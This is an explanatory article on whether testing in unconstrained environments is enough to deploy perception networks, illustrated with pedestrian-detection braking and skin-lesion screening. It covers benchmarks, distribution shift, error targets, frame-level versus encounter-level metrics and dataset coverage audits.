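# Is Testing in Unconstrained Environments Enough to Deploy a Perception Network? Pedestrian Detection and Skin-Lesion Screening

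## What field testing is and what it is asked to prove

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, mostly images, into detections (a pedestrian stands here) or classes (this lesion looks malignant). Car makers use such networks in automatic braking systems, and medical companies use them in products that screen photographs of skin. Before a network is used, somebody has to judge whether it works well enough. A common way to do this is field testing, which means running the network on images, or in settings, that the tester does not control. Engineers also call this testing in unconstrained environments, or "in the wild". Face recognition was an early case where people read too much into a good result.

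*Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, 2007) presented LFW, a database of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, taken from news articles on the web. Most researchers at the time worked with passport-style pictures, which Erik Learned-Miller, one of LFW's creators, jokingly calls "faces in a vise" in *Facial Recognition*, UMass Amherst's profile of his work. The team used "unconstrained" to mean pictures that already existed, whose composition they had not controlled, and which showed much of the everyday variation in pose, lighting, expression, age and camera quality. The main task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Nobody in the training pairs appears in the test pairs, so a program cannot succeed by memorising faces. However, the training and test pictures come from the same pool of news photographs, so a high score shows that a program copes with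 new people but not how well it copes with new kinds of photograph.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) report in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that the best reported accuracy on LFW rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% by the time they wrote. They also found that companies submitted 3 of the 38 results added to the LFW website before 2014 and 41 of the 49 added after 2016. In December 2015 the company Sighthound announced 99.79%, just ahead of Baidu's 99.77% and Google's 99.63%, according to Biometric Update's *Sighthound boasts LFW benchmark results for its facial recognition software*.

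In 2019 the creators added a disclaimer to the home page of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a face database. They wrote that they had published it to help research, not as "a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". It held very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and relatively few women, and many ethnicities barely appeared or were missing. It had too few images to support firm conclusions about any subgroup. Only a small part of it showed poor lighting, extreme poses, low resolution or partly covered faces. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposes standard information sheets for data, includes a sample sheet for LFW that similarly advises against using it for high-stakes tasks.

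Huang and his co-authors, who created the database, had acknowledged several of these gaps in 2007. They noted that few images came from extreme or very low light. They had also picked out the faces with an automatic detector, which limited the database to faces that an older program could already find and left few side views or faces seen from above or below. They added that no single "natural" distribution of faces could hold for every application, a point the later advertising left out. However varied the test images are, whether they represent a product's future inputs depends on the product.

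Learned-Miller has since argued that no "magic database" could certify every system, because any database will include too few people from some subgroup, such as Native Americans over 85 or children with autism. In *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild*, Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues (2020) write that a poor benchmark result is a warning flag, but "good performance on a benchmark is not a green light".

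### From an image to a decision

A classifier passes an image through many layers of arithmetic and outputs one number per class. For a skin lesion, it might output 0.31 for "malignant" and 0.69 for "benign". Nothing guarantees that 31 in 100 lesions with a malignant score of 0.31 are malignant, even though the scores look like probabilities. A detector also has to locate objects. It typically scores many candidate boxes across the image for "pedestrian", then discards any box that largely overlaps a higher-scoring one, so that it doesn't count the same person more than once.

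The product flags a lesion, or reports a pedestrian, when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the developer. Huang and Learned-Miller (2014) describe the same mechanism for pairs of faces in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, an update to the original report. A function computes the distance between two images, and the pair is classified as the same person if that distance is at or below a threshold θ, and as different people otherwise. Varying θ across all its possible values traces a curve of correct matches against false ones, and the area under the curve measures how well the distances separate the two groups. They pointed out that a method that never sees labelled pairs gives no way to choose a particular θ. A developer needs labelled cases to choose a threshold sensibly, and must also decide which error is worse, since a lower threshold for flagging lesions catches more melanomas but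 also flags more harmless moles.

The counts below are invented, to show how the usual measures work.

| | Pedestrian detector, 1,000 images | Skin-lesion classifier, 1,000 lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Target present | 500 pedestrians | 50 melanomas |
| Present and reported | 450 | 45 |
| Present and missed | 50 | 5 |
| Target absent | no natural count | 950 benign lesions |
| Absent but reported | 100 | 190 |
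| Absent and not reported | no natural count | 760 |

The detector's miss rate is the share of pedestrians it fails to report (50 of 500, or 10%). It produces 100 false positives in 1,000 images, or 0.1 per image. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of diseased cases it flags (45 of 50, or 90%), and its specificity is the share of healthy cases it leaves unflagged (760 of 950, or 80%). Miss rate is 100% minus sensitivity. Detectors have no equivalent of specificity because an image has no fixed number of places where a pedestrian is absent, so engineers count false positives per image instead.

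Even these simple figures depend on how closely the tester requires a reported box to match the true one. A common rule requires the area shared by the two boxes to be at least half of the total area they cover. The figures also describe single images, while a camera takes many in succession. At ten images a second, 0.1 false positives per image amounts to about one false box every second. A braking function can filter out many of these by waiting for several images to agree, so the false-positive rate for single images is not the rate at which the car brakes unnecessarily. Similarly, the detector may miss a pedestrian in one image but find them in the next.

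### How the data in use can differ from the data in the test

A network's training domain is the range of people, places, conditions and equipment its training data came from. Anything outside that range is out-of-domain, or "out-of-distribution" in much of the literature. The training domain may differ from the conditions the manufacturer sells the product for. For a driving function, those conditions are the roads, speeds, light and weather in which it should work, known as its operational design domain.

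Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational design domain, and the manufacturer has made no promises about it. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the network may never have learned it from the handful of training images available. The rare sign is more of a problem for a field test, because the product's description covers it but the test may well not include it.

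Distribution shift is any difference between the data a developer used to train or test a network and the data the network receives in use. Three kinds matter here. In the usual notation, X is the image and Y is the correct label.

With changed inputs, or covariate shift, the mix of images, P(X), changes while the correct label for any given image, P(Y|X), stays the same. Hodge and her co-authors give the example of a vision model that was trained on daytime images and then runs at night. A person in the dark should still be labeled a person, but the network has had little training in distinguishing people from shadows. Weather, a blurred lens or a loose camera mounting can also change the inputs. In skin-lesion screening, the change might be a new phone camera or patients whose skin tone was rare in the training data.

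Label shift, also called prevalence shift, is a change in how often each class occurs, P(Y), while each class looks the same as before. A detector moved from city streets to motorways meets far fewer pedestrians, so a larger share of its reports will be false. The classifier in the table flagged 235 lesions, of which 45 were melanomas, about one in five. Suppose the manufacturer offers it to the general public, where 10,000 lesions include the same number of melanomas, 50. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 45 melanomas and 1,990 benign lesions, so only about one flag in 45 is right.

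This error is easy to make with dermatology data. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that doctors order a biopsy only if a lesion already looks suspicious, so a dataset labelled entirely from biopsies does not represent pigmented lesions in general. The selection changes how the benign lesions in the dataset look as well as how frequent they are, because it removes most of those that look benign.

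The last kind of shift changes what the labels mean, so the same image can get a different label and P(Y|X) changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes this as the most severe form of shift and lists new diagnostic criteria and clinical guidelines among its causes. A related mismatch can arise without any new guideline. Castro and his co-authors distinguish a label that a doctor assigns by eye ("benign", "suspicious", "malignant") from the result of a biopsy. A network trained on the first and tested on the second has learned to predict a doctor's impression, which is a different task from finding cancer. Labelling guides for road images might also differ on whether a person pushing a bicycle or standing on an electric scooter counts as a pedestrian. A detector's score can then rise or fall even though its output is the same.

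Different kinds of shift tend to occur together, which makes them harder to correct. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) compared skin images from several US clinics with images from Australia and New Zealand, and found differences in technology, patients, season and disease prevalence all at once. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a light recalibration of the outputs can often correct for a change in prevalence, but only if nothing else has changed, while methods that correct for a new scanner fail when prevalence has also changed. The two changes can also affect a network's outputs in similar ways. If a clinic's classifier flags twice as many lesions as last year, the clinic may have sicker patients or a different camera, and its staff cannot tell which from the count alone.

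### Three activities called field testing

People use "field testing" for at least three activities, and each leaves something different uncontrolled.

A benchmark of varied images, such as LFW, is a fixed collection with known answers. Researchers like it because the tester can repeat the test exactly and compare products. But the tester does not control how the images were selected, such as which people news photographers chose, which streets a data-collection car drove along, or which patients a clinic sent for biopsy. The answers can also be wrong; the LFW home page lists at least six mislabelled pairs in the part that researchers use for reporting results. Castro and his co-authors explain that when developers keep reusing a test set, information from it leaks into development and the scores become unrealistic. More variety also does not always make a test harder. Learned-Miller and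 his co-authors point out that similar faces are harder to tell apart, so a benchmark probably overstates a system's accuracy if the people the system will be used on are more alike than those in the benchmark.

In shadow mode, the network runs on live inputs, but its outputs have no effect. A person drives while the detector records what it would have reported, or a dermatologist examines a patient without seeing the classifier's output. This removes much of the doubt about where the images come from, at least for the roads and clinics that take part. However, live images arrive without correct answers, a problem that Castro and his co-authors raise for medical systems after deployment. Testers usually rely on disagreements instead, such as a driver braking when the network has reported nothing. This method misses a pedestrian whom neither the driver nor the network detects, and a melanoma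 that both the doctor and the network classify as benign may not be biopsied. Shadow mode also can't show how people would respond to the product, since nobody sees its output.

In supervised use, the network's outputs affect real driving or patient care, but a person can intervene. A test driver can override the braking, and a doctor can disregard a flag. The tester sees what happens as a result, including how people react to false alarms. But the results depend on both the network and the supervisor. A vigilant test driver may prevent the accident that would have revealed a fault, and a doctor who has come to trust the product may look less carefully. The tester doesn't control the driver's vigilance or the doctor's trust, and either may change once ordinary customers take over. Dangerous situations are also rare, so a month of supervised driving without incident may have included few or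 none of them.

### The inference from testing to deployment

Those who cite any of these tests in a product's favour are usually relying on an argument of this form:

1. The network did well in the field.
2. The field sample resembles future use.
3. So the network will do well in use.
4. So the manufacturer may deploy it.

Companies that advertised their scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) did not state the assumption that its images resemble the conditions in which their systems would be used. The disclaimer from LFW's creators mostly listed reasons to doubt that assumption.

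Saying that a network "did well" is imprecise, partly because an average can hide a group on which it does badly. If one test image in 200 shows such a group and the network fails on half of those images, overall accuracy drops by only a quarter of a percentage point. "Well" also presupposes a standard. An assessor therefore starts by stating the intended use (who uses the product, on whom, for what decision and under which conditions) and the error that is acceptable for it. The assessor also works out at this stage how many cases the test needs, because a 90% result based on detecting 45 of 50 melanomas could have changed if a few of the patients had been different.

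Field testing most often takes on trust the premise that the test data resemble future use. An assessor can check this by auditing the data for coverage gaps, which are groups or conditions within the intended use that appear rarely or never. The audit covers pedestrians and road conditions for pedestrian detection, and patients, lesions and cameras for skin-lesion screening. An assessor can also assume that the resemblance will fail somewhere and test outside the training domain to measure how much performance falls when it does.

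Even a test sample that resembles current use supports only a prediction of how the network will perform, and that prediction can become inaccurate as streets, cameras and patients change. Assessors can check the prediction against results from cars on the road and from clinical studies, and monitoring after release continues that check for as long as people use the product.

Good performance justifies deployment only if the remaining errors are acceptable given their consequences. Learned-Miller illustrated this to UMass Amherst with face recognition, saying that nobody would demand the same tests of a social-media filter as of a police body camera that identifies people during arrests. Similarly, a pedestrian detector's miss rate might be tolerable in a car with an attentive driver but intolerable in a car without one. To judge whether the errors are acceptable, an assessor looks at what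 the product does with inputs it cannot handle, and then at the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

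## Setting the intended use and the tolerable error

More testing makes a measured error rate more precise, but it can't show whether that rate is acceptable. To judge that, an assessor has to compare it with the error rate that is tolerable in the product's intended use. Until somebody has written down both the use and the tolerable error, nobody can call a test sufficient, however many images it contains. The manufacturer also needs to set the limit before testing, because if it sees the results first, it will usually choose a limit that the product already meets.

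The target error cannot be zero. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that automated cars operate in an open world, where developers can reduce risk to a tolerable level but never remove it, and that a car also has to transport people.

The target must cover false alarms as well as misses. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), a study of robots that track people by camera, discusses an earlier laboratory test with one participant. The system had no false negatives, but it raised false alarms in 65% of frames. Its stopping rule used a person's sideways position but not their distance ahead, so it reacted to anyone in line with the robot, near or far. Most drivers would switch off a braking function that raised false alarms this often.

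### Where a braking function should work

The first step in stating a braking function's intended use is to write out its operational design domain. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) uses a short one for a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing: UK roads, in daylight, in variable weather. A product needs more detail, as in the table's invented example for pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car by itself when the car is about to hit someone.

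| Condition | Example statement |
|---|---|
| Roads | Urban and suburban public roads in the UK |
| Speed of the car | 10 to 60 km/h |
| Light | Daylight, and night where street lamps are working |
| Weather | Dry or raining; no falling snow, no dense fog |
| People | Anyone on foot or using a wheelchair, of any age, build, skin tone or clothing, alone or in a group, crossing anywhere |
| Camera | Clean or lightly scratched lens, correctly mounted |
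| Outside these limits | The function switches off and warns the driver |

Each row sets out which images the test must include and which conditions the network must handle. Some conditions are easier to exclude than others. Gauerhof and her co-authors note that excluding a condition requires measures to keep the car from operating in it. A car can easily detect that it is going too fast, and probably that it is dark. But it can't switch itself off for people in dark coats, because it would have to detect them first. The row about people therefore has to stay broad, even if the network is weakest there.

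Gauerhof and her co-authors also assume, to keep their example simple, that people cross only at the crossing. That would be dangerous in a product. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, one of the technical causes was that the software expected pedestrians to cross only at official crosswalks.

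The camera row can grow very long. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, list 22 things that can degrade a car's camera images, from a misaligned lens to an unstable power supply, and give each a few levels. A lens scratch, for instance, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. The six factors from ordinary use already produce 108 combinations. They propose attaching a named set of such conditions to every performance requirement, so that "detects pedestrians at 50 metres" always comes with the camera conditions under which it holds. Their expert input is illustrative, and they leave open how to choose the combinations that matter most.

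### What a skin-lesion product is for

For a medical product, the equivalent document is the statement of intended use. "Detects melanoma" is too vague, because it could describe at least three products that do different things.

| | Referral triage | Aid to a doctor | Direct use by consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the picture | A nurse or family doctor | The doctor examining the patient | The person with the lesion |
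| Which lesions | Those that already worried a patient or doctor | Those the doctor is unsure about | Any mark on anyone's skin |
| What the output changes | Whether, and how soon, a specialist sees the patient | Whether the doctor takes a biopsy | Whether the person sees a doctor at all |
| After a miss | The patient waits longer or goes home | The doctor may still catch it | Perhaps nobody looks again until the lesion changes |
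| After a false flag | An unnecessary specialist appointment | Perhaps an unnecessary biopsy | Worry, and a visit to a doctor |

A usable statement of intended use for the triage product might be: "The product helps decide whether adults who visit a family doctor about a pigmented lesion should be referred to a dermatologist. Trained staff photograph the lesion through a dermoscope (a magnifier with controlled lighting). The product is not for lesions under nails or on the lips."

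The figure that matters depends on the intended use. In triage, a melanoma that the classifier misses may never reach a specialist, so the sensitivity of the whole service is close to that of the classifier. When the product assists a doctor, the useful comparison is between doctors with it and the same doctors without it. A mediocre classifier might help a good doctor a little, or it might harm patients by reassuring a doctor who would otherwise have taken a biopsy. For a consumer product, the test has to cover how people actually use it on their phones, including which moles they choose to photograph, because the classifier can't flag a lesion that isn't in a photo.

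### From a harm to a requirement on the network

Once the use is fixed, the assessor can work backwards from the harm to the requirements on the network. Gauerhof and her co-authors start with a requirement that the car as a whole must stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, then ask what the object detector must deliver to make that possible.

The car travels at up to 60 km/h and should brake comfortably, so the detector must identify people on the crossing or within one metre of it from 50 metres away. The requirement treats anyone that close to the crossing as intending to cross, which errs on the side of stopping. The camera supplies 30 frames a second, and the software behind the detector ignores changes that last a single frame, so the detector may miss any given person in no more than one frame in five. It must also place each person within 50 centimetres of their true position.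 The people who label the data must therefore draw boxes that contain the whole pedestrian, since a box that cuts off an arm could make a position error look smaller than it is.

Working like this exposes assumptions that others can check, such as the 50 metres. The paper assumes that comfortable braking takes off about 20 km/h every second, but steady braking at that rate would stop the car from 60 km/h in about 25 metres. The longer distance fits braking half as hard, or a delay of a second and a half before braking. An emergency function that slows the car by 8 metres per second every second needs about 17 metres from the same speed, plus 8 metres for a half-second delay. It can wait longer for a clear view than the self-driving car can, but it brakes much harder, so a false alarm is more dangerous to the car behind. A manufacturer of emergency brakes therefore could not set unnecessary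 stops aside, as Gauerhof and her co-authors do.

A standard score may not show whether a network meets the requirement. They measured their own network's log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of permitted false alarms, and got 29% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels. But they could not tell whether it met the one-in-five rule, because they had no way to follow each person's detections from frame to frame.

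Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, address the same gap with probabilities. They observe that safety arguments tend to contain a claim about crashes per million miles and a claim about the share of images a network gets right, with nothing to connect the two. Their template multiplies three quantities for each dangerous situation:

rate of crashes caused by misses = how often the situation arises × chance of a dangerous run of misses in it × chance that such a run ends in a crash

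Suppose, using invented figures, that a manufacturer's cars meet a million situations a year in which only the braking function can prevent a collision with a pedestrian, and that the manufacturer will tolerate one collision a year caused by the network. If it cautiously assumes that every dangerous run of missed detections ends in a collision, it can allow one such run per million situations. Salay and his co-authors treat this limit as a risk budget and divide it among conditions such as rain or low sun. Suppose also that 1% of the situations involve someone in dark clothing against a dark background, and that the network has a dangerous run of misses in one in 1,000 of them. That condition alone would cause ten collisions a year, ten times the whole budget. A test of 1,000 typical encounters would include the condition about ten times, and the network would most likely pass all ten.

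### Why frame scores mislead

The remaining step, from a run of misses to a miss rate for single frames, is where the arithmetic most often goes wrong.

A car might fail to brake only if its network misses the same pedestrian in ten frames in a row. If the network misses 10% of pedestrians in single frames and each miss is independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the network instead misses one pedestrian in ten in every frame because of a dark coat, and always detects everyone else, its single-frame miss rate is still 10%, but the car fails to brake for one pedestrian in ten.

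Real networks fall between these extremes, and a small share of hard cases is enough to move one away from the safer extreme. If 5% of pedestrians are hard cases that the network misses in 90% of frames, and it misses the rest in about 6%, the average miss rate is again 10%, but the network misses roughly one pedestrian in 57 in all ten frames.

The frame miss rate that meets the budget of one lost pedestrian in a million depends on whether misses are independent across frames. If they are, a rate of 25% would meet it. If a person missed in one frame stays missed, the rate has to be one in a million.

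According to Salay and his co-authors, errors caused by rain can be treated as independent, since the drops differ in every frame, but errors caused by how an object's surface reflects light will recur, because the surface stays the same. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows how wrongly assuming independence affects a tracker, the program that links detections over time. In one case, the detector lost a car that the tracker had been following for three time steps, probably because the car was distant and its black paint absorbed the laser light. A tracker that treats misses as independent, with a 5% chance each, would lower its estimate that the car exists from 99.9% to 11% after those three misses. With persistent misses built in, the estimate stays at 87.5%. This helps only with objects the detector has already found, and Motro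 and Ghosh are clear that a tracker cannot correct the detector's misses.

*GateTrace* (2026) measures the effect on people by counting whole crossings that trackers miss in footage of crowds. Among crossings that human reviewers had confirmed, the widely used tracker ByteTrack missed 8 of 18 when the person was poorly visible and none of 18 when the person was clearly visible. In the same study, frame scores and crossing counts ranked two trackers in opposite orders in only 3 of 56 comparisons. A developer can therefore mostly rely on frame scores to choose between two systems, but an assessor can't use them to tell how many people the better one will miss.

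A requirement can directly limit consecutive misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, after which five more lead to a crash. The one-in-five rule of Gauerhof and her co-authors applies to each person separately, so a network that misses one person in a dark coat in every frame fails it, even if its average miss rate is under 20%.

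Frame scores also give every miss the same weight. In a scenario built for *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches an intersection while its detector misses another vehicle on a collision course. The F1 score, a common measure that combines misses and false alarms, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which every reported object was real, but one of the four missed objects was a cyclist in danger. Precision is 100%, while the paper's safety score is zero. Both examples come from papers promoting their own metrics. Although *EPSM* acknowledges that ordinary scores reflect safety in most scenarios, a braking function exists to handle the exceptions.

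### Moving from the clinic to the general public

A skin-lesion product faces the prevalence shift described earlier when it moves from a specialist clinic to the general public. Suppose its classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and assesses 10,000 lesions. For illustration, melanoma prevalence might be 2% in a specialist clinic and 0.2% for a product used by the general public.

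| Among 10,000 lesions | 2% prevalence | 0.2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 200 | 20 |
| Melanomas flagged | 190 | 19 |
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 1 |
| Benign lesions flagged | 4,900 | 4,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 3.7% | 0.38% |
| Flags for each melanoma found | 27 | 264 |
| Share of unflagged lesions that are benign | 99.80% | 99.98% |

With sensitivity s, specificity c and prevalence p, the share of flags that are correct is sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)). When p is small, the false flags, given by the second term in the denominator, far outnumber the correct ones.

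The classifier misses one melanoma in 20 when the public uses it, just as it did in the clinic. A manufacturer could still present the move to the public as an improvement, because misses fall from ten to one and 99.98% of the lesions that the product clears are benign. But melanoma is so rare among these lesions that a product that never flagged anything would be right about 99.8% of the lesions it cleared. If the public submits a million lesions instead of 10,000, the classifier will miss 100 melanomas, and there may be no doctor to catch them.

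The number of flags hardly changes, at about 5,000 in each setting, but a tenth as many melanomas are found. If each flag means an appointment, finding one cancer takes 264 appointments, compared with 27 in the clinic. To get back to 27 without losing any sensitivity, the developer would have to raise specificity from 50% to about 95%. The developer could instead narrow the intended use, for example to people with a mole that has recently changed, which raises the prevalence among the lesions submitted.

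People also have more than one mole. At 95% specificity, someone who photographs 30 harmless moles has about a 79% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. An error rate per lesion can therefore look tolerable even when the resulting rate per customer is too high, much as a pedestrian detector's score per frame may not show how it performs over a whole encounter.

All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the network moves from the clinic to the public, and they probably won't. Among the public, more of the benign lesions will be obviously harmless, which should raise specificity, but some melanomas may be earlier and subtler, which would lower sensitivity. Poor photographs could lower both. We can't tell from the clinic's results how these effects add up, so the network needs a new test when its intended use changes.

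### What to compare the product with

A tolerable error is usually tolerable by comparison with something, and the choice of yardstick can decide the outcome.

The average human driver is the most popular benchmark for automated cars. A German government ethics commission adopted a version of it in 2017, saying that automated systems should cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen accept it as a necessary condition but show that it is hard to define. National averages include old cars, snow, dangerous rural roads and drunk drivers, so a new car on dry city streets has a large advantage unrelated to its software. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five. The public may not accept average safety. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites research in which most people rated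 themselves better than average at driving, and an experiment in which people wanted automated cars to be much safer than human drivers before accepting them. For skin lesions, the "average human" could be a dermatologist, a family doctor or the patient looking in a mirror, and a manufacturer can make its result look much better by choosing the patient.

A careful human is a stricter standard and closer to how courts think. It leaves impaired drivers out of the baseline and applies to individual failures as well as totals. Koopman and Widen argue that a computer that runs a red light and kills someone should not escape blame because it drives well on average, since "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". The standard suits errors that any attentive person would have avoided, such as failing to see a pedestrian in plain daylight, but it is less help with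 errors peculiar to machines.

Existing technology is often the fairest comparison, because it is what the customer would otherwise have. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that have 10% fewer deaths than the general fleet only because they have automatic emergency braking, while turning on the automation makes the same cars less safe. They call this a risk subsidy. An analysis they cite gives the idea some support, estimating that early users of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than off. A new pedestrian detector should therefore be compared with the one in last year's model, and a triage product with the referral service that patients already have.

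Finally, a manufacturer can promise no added harm to any subgroup. Koopman and Widen quote the example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves a net 900 lives but shifts risk onto people who didn't choose the product. A skin classifier that finds more melanomas overall, but fewer on dark skin than the doctors it replaces, raises the same objection. This standard is the hardest to check because the test data must include enough cases from each subgroup.

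Koopman and Widen want a product to pass all of these tests and comply with industry standards and the regulator's rules. That seems right for a product that can kill people who never agreed to use it. An assessor should at least require a like-for-like comparison with what people have now and a limit on harm to each subgroup.

### The argument for deploying early

A demanding safety standard can lead to more deaths by delaying a system that would save lives. The best-known attempt to estimate this harm is *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. It compares two futures. In one, Americans can buy automated cars from 2020 that are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the cars improve to about 90% safer by 2035. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040,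 when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early cars have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios the researchers ran, and in the near term in most of them.

People die on the roads every year, so a small safety advantage adds up if it starts 20 years earlier. Cars that travel more miles also gather more experience and improve faster. If developers could improve the cars just as quickly without selling them, waiting would do much less harm.

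In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) state that the user, not the model, supplies the figures for how fast automated cars will spread and improve. The user also supplies the cars' initial safety advantage, so the model assumes what a test would have to establish. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted method for telling whether a given car was safer than a human driver. Koopman and Widen point out that the US has about one road death per 74 million miles, while robotaxi companies in 2023 were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each, far too few to reveal a 10% difference in deaths. They add that every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one faulty update could cause a cluster of serious crashes that no one could have predicted from the fleet's earlier record.

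They also object to who is harmed by the errors. Early deployment may expose today's pedestrians to risk for the benefit of future road users, and a lower death total does not show who is still dying. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right bar lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops autonomous vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the work.

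The argument for early deployment is stronger for automatic emergency braking than for a consumer skin-screening app. If the braking system misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, so an imperfect system can save lives from the first day, provided that it seldom brakes for nothing and drivers don't come to rely on it. An app that calls a melanoma harmless may stop someone from making an appointment they would otherwise have made. The app is also less likely to improve with use, because its maker may never find out about the error, while a car maker will usually hear about a crash.

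## Checking which pedestrians and road conditions the data cover

A coverage audit compares a product's statement of intended use, such as the earlier one for emergency braking, with the developer's data. The auditor counts the examples of each kind of person and condition and looks for gaps.

Training data and test data need separate audits because gaps in them have different effects. If children are rare in the training data, the network may detect them badly, and testing is unlikely to reveal this if children are also rare in the test data.

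### How to carry out the audit

1. List the attributes that the intended use implies, and give each a few levels.
2. Label each pedestrian and scene in the data with those levels.
3. Count the distinct people at each level, and then in each combination of levels.
4. Mark the cells that are empty or nearly empty, and separately mark those where nobody has recorded the attribute.
5. For each marked cell, collect more data, restrict the use, or accept the gap and write down the reasons.

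The count should be of distinct people rather than images, because video produces many images of the same person. Ten seconds of footage of one pedestrian at 30 frames a second gives 300 images of that person in the same coat. Caltech, an older American benchmark taken from video, contains only 1,273 distinct people by one count.

Suppose the auditor uses three levels each for age, mobility and clothing, and two each for light, weather and whether something partly hides the person. That makes 216 combinations, even before adding skin tone, build or distance. As a more manageable minimum, the auditor can check that the data include every pair of levels from different factors, such as "child" with "night" or "wheelchair" with "rain". There are 93 such pairs, and each pedestrian covers 15 of them. The auditor then adds combinations of three or more levels that look dangerous, such as a child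 at night stepping out from behind a parked car.

Part of the result might look like this, with invented counts:

| Distinct people in the test data | Day, dry | Day, rain | Night, dry | Night, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults walking | 6,200 | 710 | 1,900 | 160 |
| Children walking | 240 | 18 | 21 | 0 |
| Wheelchair users | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| People pushing a pram or bicycle | 310 | 25 | 60 | 2 |
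| People in long robes or capes | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

The manufacturer cannot exclude children or people in dark coats from the intended use. It could exclude rainy nights, but then the braking function would be unavailable when drivers see worst. So it has to collect more data.

Ordinary driving won't record enough wheelchair users. About one person in 1,000 in this table uses a wheelchair, and about one in 60 appears at night in rain. If wheelchair use is unrelated to these conditions, a car has to pass nearly 60,000 people, on average, to record one wheelchair user on a rainy night. The manufacturer would do better to recruit volunteers who use wheelchairs and film them on as many different streets as it can.

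No one can tell whether the last row has a gap until it has labels. Accepting a gap might be reasonable for people in carnival costumes, if the record includes how rare they are, what other evidence suggests the network will detect them, and who agreed to accept the gap.

### Situation coverage

This grid is a form of situation coverage, a measure of which outside conditions a test includes. Researchers at the University of York proposed situation coverage in 2015. Software testers usually measure how much of the code a test runs, but that shows little about a neural network, which performs much the same arithmetic on every image.

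Shahbeigi and colleagues use their list of camera faults from the previous section to write requirements. They keep only the faults that change the brightness or position of pixels, since the others don't alter the network's input. The same rule would keep a wheelchair or a long robe in a pedestrian grid and leave out deafness, which may change how a person behaves but not how they look. The researchers also drop combinations of faults that can't occur together, which cuts the grid for ordinary-use faults from 144 cells to 108.

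Shahbeigi and her co-authors divide faults into five groups, which produce grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells. A team could work through all 252 cells. But a scratched lens belongs to one group and low light to another, so no cell describes a scratched lens at night. Crossing all five grids would include such combinations, but it would give more than 80 million cells, far too many to work through. Shahbeigi and her co-authors have only proposed the method and haven't tried it on a dataset.

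### Requirements that a dataset can fail

A grid is more useful if someone has defined in advance what would count as a failure. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2025), describes how to do this under ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. They map each safety requirement, and each part of the operational design domain, to a requirement on the data. Then they search for omissions with guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong", a technique from hazard analysis. For example, an engineer applying "no" to "pedestrians at night" would ask what happens if the data contain none.

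Of the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800, completeness and independence matter most here. Completeness means that the data cover the intended inputs, so a dataset without night images is incomplete if the car will drive at night. Independence means that information doesn't leak from the training data into the test data. Developers violate independence when they put neighbouring frames of one video into both sets, or film both sets on the same streets. Abbaspour and his co-authors cite work on two mapping datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which cars revisited the same places for training and testing. Scores dropped significantly once researchers used different places for each. An auditor should therefore count distinct streets as well as distinct people.

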